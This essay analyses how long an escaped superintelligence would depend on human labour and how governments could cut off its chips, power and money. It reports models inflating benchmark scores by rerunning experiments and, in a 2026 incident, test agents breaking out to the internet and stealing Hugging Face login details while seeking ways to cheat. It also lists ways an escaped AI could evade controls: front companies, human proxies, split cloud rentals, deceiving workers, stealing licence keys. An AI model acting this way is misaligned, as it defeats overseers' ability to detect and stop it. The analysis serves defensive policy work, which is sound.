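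METR also described limits to its assessment. Companies could redact private information or withdraw without any announcement, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

### Can current models improve themselves?

In the most direct recent test of whether AI can invent better ways to train AI, the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (about two days on 64 chips) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

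GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35 percent on a generous reading, but Sol's method made training much slower and seems to have come from techniques the model already knew.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their own records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, it would handicap an AI working on itself, because if the AI misjudged which changes helped, it would spend scarce computing time on changes that did nothing.

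Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper but still did not match it. This suggests that they had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The agents had been given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing time. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

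Other evidence points to rapid improvement. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to speed up a training program using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This figure is not the progress multiplier of *AI 2027*, because it compares two AIs on one task with people still in charge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AIs need for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

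Companies have also handed more of the work to AI than Epoch AI's result might suggest. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did the later training of a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said that people made less than 10% of the decisions about direction in its incremental research. It also said that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

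Epoch AI's test is some evidence that an AI like GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped and working alone with a few dozen chips, would not have turned itself into a superintelligence within weeks. It cannot show that a superintelligence would improve slowly, because a superintelligence is by definition far better at research than the people whose method the models failed to match. The test also covered only one technique on a small budget, and did not allow for thousands of copies working together.

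The need to run experiments would probably limit a stronger system too. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think 50 times faster than a person, so together they do as much thinking as 15 million researchers. Yet they speed up progress only about 50 times, because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to test all their ideas. OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and an escaped system would leave most of that behind. If progress were proportional to the computing power available for experiments, a system that escaped with a hundredth of OpenBrain's computing power would need almost two years to make the progress that Agent-4 makes in a week.

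That probably underestimates the system, since better thinking gets more out of each experiment. AI 2027 has Agent-4 design its successor largely by working out how its own network functions, a kind of research chosen partly because it takes more thought than computing power. A system could also do most of its improving inside the company before leaving. How long people could still stop it would then depend very little on research and mostly on how fast it could get money, machines and allies.

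## How long would it need people to keep it running?

An escaped superintelligence on today's hardware would need people to generate its electricity, cool its chips, replace broken parts and make new ones. It could last for years without some of this work but only seconds without the rest.

### What the machines need

Cooling is the most urgent need. Many AI data centres pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that if the pumps stop, chips with the usual water-cooled plates have only seconds before they slow down, shut down or suffer damage, while servers in tanks of coolant have minutes, sometimes tens of minutes. The equipment also needs regular maintenance. Davis (2026), in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance*, describes staff who check the tube connections and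 maintain the chemistry of the coolant, which contains additives against corrosion and biological growth.

A data centre that loses grid power runs on batteries first. These usually last between about one minute, at the largest cloud companies, and thirty minutes, according to jasonagee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*. Diesel generators then take over. They can run on fuel stored at the site for up to 96 hours, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, before someone has to deliver more.

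The grid needs people too. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, reports that power plants have traditionally planned to house essential staff on site in an emergency, such as the loss of 40 percent of their control-room operators. *'Abnormal system.' Grid operators brace for the worst* (Vasquez, 2020) reports that in April 2020 the body that oversees the American grid worried that the pandemic might leave too few employees to direct the flow of electricity safely. These reports show when managers become alarmed, but not how long a grid would run with nobody in the control room.

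Broken parts cause problems more slowly. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. Some errors required a manual reset or a restart of the whole server. One restart took 23 hours, and one memory fault lasted 17 days because nobody was watching for it. An AI in control of the servers could do much of the watching and restarting, but it would need a technician to replace a GPU that kept failing. Without technicians, a data centre would probably lose one server after another.

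### How long chips last

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes an unnamed Google architect who gives a much lower figure, one to three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that remark to what looks like an interview by a company that pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour, an arrangement that rewards them for sounding certain.

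Goedecke also collected evidence that chips can last longer. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. The best data come from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of the GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of those nearest the cold air had survived, and more than 60 percent of those farthest from it. Microsoft's cloud business kept several older types of GPU for about seven to nine years, according to ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation*.

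If GPUs kept failing at Titan's rates, half of those in the warm positions would still work after about eight years, and half of those in the cool positions after almost 40. Hardware usually fails faster as it ages, and newer chips draw more power, so 40 years is too optimistic. But five to seven years still looks low for well-kept chips.

Companies often replace chips that still work. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an investor's view that AI hardware is worthless in as little as three years, but this refers to its value to a business. Goedecke cites an estimate that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, so a company that is short of electricity may do best to throw its A100s away. An escaped system that could not buy B100s would keep its A100s.

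It could therefore survive for years without new chips. But it could not expand beyond the chips that already exist without making more, which takes a long chain of specialists. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes stages that cannot replace one another. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. These companies depend on other suppliers, including mines for very pure quartz.

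| What people provide | How long the system could go without it | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Seconds to tens of minutes | Maintaining pumps, tubes and coolant |
| Grid electricity | Up to about four days | Running power stations and lines; delivering diesel |
| Repairs | Longer, with fewer servers as time passes | Replacing GPUs and other parts |
| New chips | Several years, without growing | Mining, chemicals, chip factories and the machines inside them |

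### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the chips, power plants, mines and robots as well as the software. An AI that could run all of these would still not qualify if people had never put it in charge of enough of them. In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

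Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, thought this was far too soon, and the two debated it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee saw a less than 10 percent chance that AI would stop needing people within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Machines are still a long way from running without people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing people from any major sector would still cut its output to zero. Without farmers, for example, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. She expects that within a couple of years AI will be able to carry on AI research without people, at least badly. The AIs this research produced would then quickly learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, and the main remaining task would be to build enough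 robots and put them to work.

Both forecasts assume that companies keep automating for profit, so they don't directly estimate how long an escaped system would need people. If Cotra's ten-year forecast is right, a system that escaped in 2035 might need people for only one more year, while one that escaped in 2027 would need them for about nine, unless it could speed up the automation or people stopped it.

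**Robots.** Lee says physical technology almost always takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, whose delivery robot is a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but such robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human maintenance work and thin profits held them back. A robot that replaces people is much harder to build, because it needs something like a human hand, with many touch sensors, and has to work for years without expensive repairs. Once somebody has a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

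Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If better AI fixes that, the robots already in production become useful, and the question is how fast their number grows.

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. If the robots last, there will be a million by the seventh year and 100 million by the fourteenth. If each one instead had to go back to the factory after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, and the factory replaced it, there would not be a million working at once until the fourteenth year. Robots that last only a week would therefore delay the AI about as much as needing a hundred times as many durable ones.

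**Knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more intelligent AIs will be able to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

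Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, suggested that running TSMC's factories without people would be hugely profitable. Lee was unsure. He said it would save thousands of salaries but might not make the factories run much faster, and he assumed that most of the routine work was already automatic. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but thought a shortage of experts whose knowledge is hard to transfer might be what limits expansion.

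Their disagreement about profit goes beyond chips. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap, specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. This arrangement would be profitable and could last for decades, during which the AI would still depend on people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

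Cotra thinks a superintelligence could stop depending on people without using robots. From a data centre, it could direct people and machines in biology laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but finds it plausible that this would take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where airplanes outdo birds in some respects but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. For a superintelligence, this may be the most important disagreement, because better thinking could save the most time on this route. It is also the route we have the least evidence about.

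They agreed more about what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoids companies make and how good they are. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair, and would accept that he was wrong if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would like a graph of improvement in robotic hands, and would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely. They differ over specialised machines. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role, whereas Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work as progress.

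She also wants someone to map the whole production chain and count the people in it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses public data to trace links between organisations, from hardware manufacturers to users, but does not count their workers.

### A robot economy within a year

Daniel Kokotajlo expects people to become unnecessary much sooner after superintelligence arrives. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a company with a superintelligence would probably buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots use similar parts. The first robots would help build more factories and mines, which would produce more robots.

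Kokotajlo bases his estimate on wartime production. American car factories helped to increase aircraft production enormously during the Second World War, and Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, up from perhaps a few hundred when the war began. He guesses that a superintelligence would manage such a conversion about five times faster. He argues that some industrialists are far quicker than others who are also very good, which suggests that people are nowhere near the limit. If Elon Musk is twice as fast as his rivals, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. In Rodriguez's summary of the interview, the robot economy arrives "in months", but Kokotajlo himself said that it takes "a whole year" in *AI 2027*, because of regulation and other ordinary obstacles.

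There could be money to build the robots if they were good enough. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. Lee worries that it would need expensive repairs before then.

Kokotajlo's one-year timeline also depends on political will. In his account, investors want the profits and governments want the robots before a rival country has them. An escaped system that governments were trying to stop could not openly convert a car industry, so it would have to hide its role or already have a government on its side. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI secretly takes over one country and builds its robots there. This also takes around a year, and the main difficulty is chip factories. The project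 is hard to hide and is most vulnerable to attack while it is under way.

### One AI, two robots and a solar panel

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI could do without an industrial economy from the beginning. In his thought experiment, everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from spare parts for the copies to operate.

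Byrnes thinks the equipment would last long enough. Solar panels work for about 30 years, and an AI that could not make new chips would carefully keep the ones it had cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and he thinks data centres hold hundreds of millions more. Cheap student-built robots can already vacuum and cook a meal. Eventually the AI would make its own chips, perhaps with electron beams, which draw circuits very slowly but require much simpler machines than today's chip factories use. People would never pay for warehouses holding millions of those machines, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might build them.

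A critic replied that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Power stations would fail first, leaving the AI without electricity within two weeks. The critic had also estimated that an AI which took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and the easily accessible resources would be gone.

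Byrnes answered that he had put the solar panel in the story so that the AI would not need the grid. A good electrical engineer could connect a chip to a panel with car batteries and other common parts. The critic then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

The argument depends heavily on how much hardware one copy needs. Byrnes assumes one chip. The *AI 2027* model would need 32 H100s, which would draw about 22 kilowatts at up to 700 watts each. If solar panels produced a fifth of their rated power on average, that would take about 280 large panels, and somebody would have to connect them before the people died. Fortune (2025) describes networks that join unused chips in homes, offices and universities into one system, but these are slower than chips in one building, and their connections also need power and maintenance.

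Even if Byrnes is right about what such an AI could do, the AI might not be willing to rely on it. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would first want to test whether it could make chips and run a grid, because otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. A working chip factory would be much easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals. But the AI would only have to take that risk if it wanted to be rid of people.

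### Needing people without needing their consent

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have no reason to hurry to become independent of people. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book, they guess that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. On this view, it would not need to be self-sufficient when it escaped, because it could let people run the power stations for as long as that was convenient.

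If so, the forecasts of how long a system would need human labour don't show how long people could withhold it. Cotra herself thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on people for important physical work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but human extinction only in 10 to 20. By those estimates, people could survive for 5 to 19 years after losing control.

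The simplest way to get labour is to pay for it. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to begin by hiring millions of people, many of them untrained, and coaching them through their phones on tasks such as fitting parts together. *The industrial explosion* also places AI-directed human labour before fully automatic factories, because this stage requires advances only in thinking and could in principle start quickly. In both accounts the workers are ordinary employees, and they might not know or care who wrote their instructions.

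Whether an AI could coerce the people it needs depends more on how many there are. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks an AI that directed its workers through cameras and earpieces would also need tens of millions, because the work is spread across the world and some of it, such as mining in Chile, has to be done on site. Cotra wants to track the number as it falls, since an AI might be able to threaten a few thousand workers into helping, or find enough volunteers. AI Impacts likewise considers it much harder to enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills than to win over a small, selected group.

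That is a good argument that an AI could not control the whole supply chain by force. It is a weaker argument against deception, because most of those tens of millions of people would never have to make a decision about the AI. Lee hopes that people with earpieces would refuse to put up with such an arrangement, but they would have to know about it first. A technician replaces a pump because an employer pays for the repair, and a power station supplies whoever is connected to the grid. Tens of millions of people could keep an escaped system running for years while only a handful knew it existed.

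## Can slow measures cut off what it needs?

Governments may not have to be quick if an escaped superintelligence needs outside supplies for years. They could take three months to ban companies from renting it chips and another six to persuade other countries to do the same, and the system might still run short of hardware long before it could make its own. Unlike a shutdown, which has to reach every copy at about the same time, an embargo can start with gaps. A system that needs spare parts this year will need them again next year, so governments can close one source of supply after another.

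This is the strongest case for slow processes. It assumes that the system does not gain power over governments while its supplies run down.

Governments can act within days if they already have the legal powers. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting advanced chips abroad. It came into force three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Faisal reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) that data centres already supplying such companies above a set limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

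New powers take much longer. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. On December 3, 2026, it got the last approval it needed to join the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill gives chipmakers another 180 days after it passes (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*), so the first compulsory check would come more than two years after the bill was introduced. Congress would probably act faster in an AI emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

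### When people have leverage

Withholding supplies gives people leverage over the system only under four conditions:

1. They know what it depends on.
2. They can withhold it.
3. They can bear the cost of doing so.
4. They can stop anyone else from supplying it.

People already know that the system needs chips, electricity and repairs, but they may not know which of a cloud company's thousands of customers is the system. If they can't tell, they have to cut off every customer, which costs far more. Better investigation therefore makes an embargo less expensive as well as more accurate.

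Even chips, which look like the easiest supply to withhold because so few companies make them, may be hard to keep from a superintelligence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that China's Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC in Taiwan, despite American controls. A superintelligence would presumably be at least as good at setting up front companies, and it could manage with far fewer chips. With 20,000 H100s, it could run about 600 copies of a model the size of the one in *AI 2027*.

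The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because one willing supplier may be enough to give the superintelligence what it needs. That supplier could be a state that breaks with the others, which a later section covers, or a company that doesn't know who its customer is.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Under "know your customer" rules, a cloud company has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for, much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and finds this one technically straightforward for a single company. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts, so a company that learned a customer was a front for the system could cut that customer off the same day.

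The simplest way for the system to pass identity checks would be to use people with real passports. It could also split its work among several cloud companies or move to a country with weaker rules. The new American rule applies only to data centres that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to Chinese companies. An H100 counts for roughly 16,000 points, so the limit is about 750 H100s. If a rule against rogue AI had the same limit for each data centre, a front company could run 23 copies of the *AI 2027* model at each site without a licence.

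If the system spreads its rentals across many companies, they can counter this by comparing their customers. Nvidia reportedly now demands customer lists from the companies that rent out its chips, and could use them to spot a customer with accounts at ten companies. But it would see nothing unusual if the system used a different front for each account.

Cloud companies could also look at how customers use the chips. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The software also detects only training, but an escaped system would already be trained, and running it would look much like running any other large model.

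### Chip registers and location tracking

A chip register would give every advanced chip a number and record where it goes from the factory to the scrapyard. Fewer than two dozen factories made these chips in 2023, so governments could register new chips there.

Location checks would show whether a chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

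The American chip industry's trade association called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would make its own tracking tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The tool covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about 5 percent of the number Huawei allegedly obtained.

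A location check does not show what a chip is running, so the system could still rent chips that are at their registered locations. It could also use old, unregistered chips. Tracking would help most once investigators had another lead, such as a suspicious payment, and needed to know which building to visit.

### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes putting a security module in each data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its licence key expired, so the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew the key periodically.

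With such chips, people could refuse to renew the licences of a suspect data centre, or of all data centres, and wait for them to expire, without having to find every copy of the system. If licences lasted 30 days and expired evenly through the month, the system would lose half its licensed chips within 15 days and the rest within 30. Shorter licences would work faster, but a fault at the licensing office would also stop ordinary users' chips sooner.

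CNAS estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to design the module. Ansari adds four years before enough chips have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Chips already in use would not have the module, and many could keep working for years. CNAS suggests an early version that companies could install on existing chips through a software update, but owners might refuse the update.

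A capable system could try to steal the keys, bribe or threaten the people who issue them, or have human helpers open the chips. CNAS concedes that commercial security features are not usually meant to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari describes a tougher design with thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, so that breaking one would not unlock the rest. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

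Many states would not accept a licensing office that let another country switch off their computers. One proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to approve each licence. This would make abuse harder and disagreement less dangerous in an emergency, because the licences would expire and the chips would stop if the governments could not agree to renew them. If the governments instead had to agree before cutting anyone off, the AI would keep its chips for as long as they argued.

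### Limits on chip production

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. They think rival states could easily verify the halt, because the factories are huge, expensive and fragile, and satellites and electricity records can show whether they are running. They rate the technology for this as ready.

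How soon production would fall depends mainly on politics. One bill now attached to the US defence bill would give partner countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines. Those controls concern sales to China, but a worldwide halt would need a far broader agreement.

A halt would slow the system's growth, possibly by a large amount, but would not shut down any of its copies. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early halt would keep most of the chips behind that growth out of the system's reach. The system could respond by collecting existing chips, using its own more efficiently, or trying to build a chip factory, though a factory would be much harder to hide.

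### Payments and work

Without money, the superintelligence would have to steal computing power or persuade people to donate it. A bank can freeze an account as soon as it knows the account belongs to the superintelligence, but stricter checks across the financial system would take months or years to introduce. Barnett and colleagues suggest requiring strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, for online financial services and freelancing websites.

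The system could avoid some of these checks with cryptocurrency. It could also run an ordinary software company with human directors and satisfied customers. Banks would have no obvious reason to freeze that company's accounts, although the payments would leave records that investigators could follow later.

Governments could also make it a crime to knowingly work for the system. Barnett and colleagues propose publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with rogue AIs, and a law would give people who recognised such an employer a stronger reason to refuse. It would not affect the far larger number who didn't know they were working for one. Governments could reach some of them indirectly by requiring employers and contractors to find out who their final customer is, as trade sanctions already do.

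Such a law would matter most for specialists whom the system could not easily replace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the AI research it would ban. Governments could interview and watch a group of that size. A superintelligence would not need human AI researchers, but it might need the engineers who keep chip factories running, and governments could interview and watch them too.

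### Why most of MIRI's measures come too early

Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting training and restricting inference, which means running a trained model. Once a dangerous system exists, rules on training matter less, and governments have to control what runs on the world's chips.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is mainly about training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

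The two limits reinforce each other. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a cluster of 16 would take

**10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years**

to reach the banned amount. The same limits would hinder an escaped system that wanted to train a larger successor from scratch.

They would do much less to stop it from running. The *AI 2027* model needs 32 H100s, too many for an unmonitored site, but the compressed version that barely fits on eight would be within the limit. Copies in monitored data centres might also escape notice. Inspectors there would first check whether the chips were training a new AI or running an existing one. The agreement allows existing AIs to keep running, so inspectors would also have to identify which model was running to catch the system. Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would require more invasive measures,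 and they want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous AI.

Barnett and colleagues describe a plan closer to this problem, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments do little until AI has caused substantial harm. They first deal with the emergency, then either shut chips off completely or allow only work they have verified. Allowing only verified work would work better against an escaped system than searching for suspicious customers, because it would stop anything inspectors could not identify. But it would take time to set up. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on both the development and the use of AI in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort.

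These measures work far better in data centres than on ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible, especially if many copies were running on people's own machines. They add that regulating a dangerous AI after its release "may not be possible at all". The draft agreement would still give governments resources that would be useful in an emergency, including a map of the world's AI chips, inspectors with access to them and a working communication channel between Washington and Beijing.

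### Trading maintenance for restraint

People could also bargain with the system, keeping its machines running in return for limits on what it does, such as staying at agreed sites and building no robots. Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, argues in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) that physical dependence makes such deals possible, because an AI that cannot maintain its own hardware has a reason to trade with those who can. People might even deliberately delay its independence to keep this leverage, though he warns that this could entrench the conflict.

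Yamakawa also asked several language models how hard it would be for AI to master 21 technologies it would need to survive alone. Their answers suggested that full independence could take more than a century with current technology, but much less with human help. Answers from 2024 chatbots are weak evidence about how long independence would take. But if they are right about the value of human help, the system has a strong reason to make a deal with humans, and their help could shorten the time it has to keep that deal.

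One objection is that the system would keep its side of the deal only until it no longer needed people. It could even break the deal immediately if it had a year's supply of spare parts and expected to be independent in a year. People could make cheating harder by delivering parts in small amounts and inspecting its sites for robots and chipmaking equipment. But they could not easily tell whether it was doing forbidden research or had undeclared copies of itself.

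The deal would also break down if the system could buy the same help elsewhere, so governments would have to control suppliers almost as tightly as under an embargo. Even then, they would mainly gain time. That could be very useful if they used it to find hidden copies or install better controls, but the delay would work against them if the system gained more from each month than they did.

### If the system keeps improving

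Time is much more valuable to a system that can improve on the chips it already holds. Suppose an embargo stops all new supplies, and each year the system loses a share *f* of its chips to breakdowns and police raids. Each year it also finds ways to do *g* times as much with each remaining chip. What it can do then changes every year by a factor of

**(1 − *f*) × *g***

A system of fixed ability has *g* = 1, so any loss weakens it. If it lost 20 percent of its chips a year, it would fall to half its original strength in about three years. An improving system weakens only if *f* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*.

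Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If the system improved its use of chips at that rate, people would have to remove more than two-thirds of them every year to make it weaker. At the same rate, the *AI 2027* model would need 16 H100s instead of 32 after less than eight months, and only one after a little over three years. The estimate describes progress by the whole industry, which has far more chips for experiments than a hunted superintelligence would have but is worse at research.

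| Measure | Time to start | System of fixed ability | System that keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Days with existing powers, years without | Investigators learn its habits and find more of its accounts | It gets better at passing as a normal customer |
| Location tracking | About six months after a law passes | Shows where its chips could be | It may need too few chips to stand out |
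| Renewable licences | Five and a half to eight years | Stop every licensed chip it uses | Still stop them, unless it breaks the licensing system |
| Limits on production | Months or longer | It shrinks as its chips fail | Better software can make up for lost chips |
| Controls on payments and work | The same day for a known account, longer for new laws | It can afford less hardware and help | It needs less of both |
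| Bargaining | Whenever both sides can agree | Could last as long as it needs people | It may need people for less time |

Measures that only stop the system from getting more hardware lose their effect first, because it can compensate by using the chips it already has more efficiently. Measures that stop chips from running stay effective longer, because a copy cannot run on a chip that lacks a valid licence or electricity, however good its software is.

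Chip licences still work only on the chips they cover. Once a copy of the system could run on a single H100, it could also run on a few good gaming computers, and CNAS designed its licences mainly for data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all. If governments ordered licensed chips only after the escape, a system that improved threefold every year could therefore move to computers the licences don't cover at least two years before enough licensed chips were in use.

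## How fast did institutions react to the AI escapes of 2026?

Assessing the timing condition requires figures for how long people take to notice an escape, agree on a response and carry it out. Some real figures come from 2026, when AI agents at several companies broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The escapes were only partial, because the models kept running on machines that their developers could switch off.

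The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from a server inside the company. Agents in earlier training runs had learned to use that server as a message board and a route to the internet. The agents in the July test did the same, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat.

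### Fifty-four days to the decisive alert

OpenAI gave most of the dates below in a technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first reach the internet without permission | 0 |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue | 32 |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairs | 40 |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet | 43 |
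| July 10–11 | Agents find Hugging Face users' login details and break in | 45–46 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 51 |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 55 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | 56 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all use of the research model | 60 |

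The alert that made OpenAI stop the tests came 54 days after the first unintended access. That is close to the 60 days people took to notice in the earlier hypothetical case.

That count may be unfair to OpenAI. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" new model to June 11, so the model that led the attack was probably not involved in May. OpenAI's repairs also blocked the routes that agents had used, though the repaired server kept agents off the internet for less than two days. If the count starts on July 8, when agents found a new way out, the alert took eleven and a half days.

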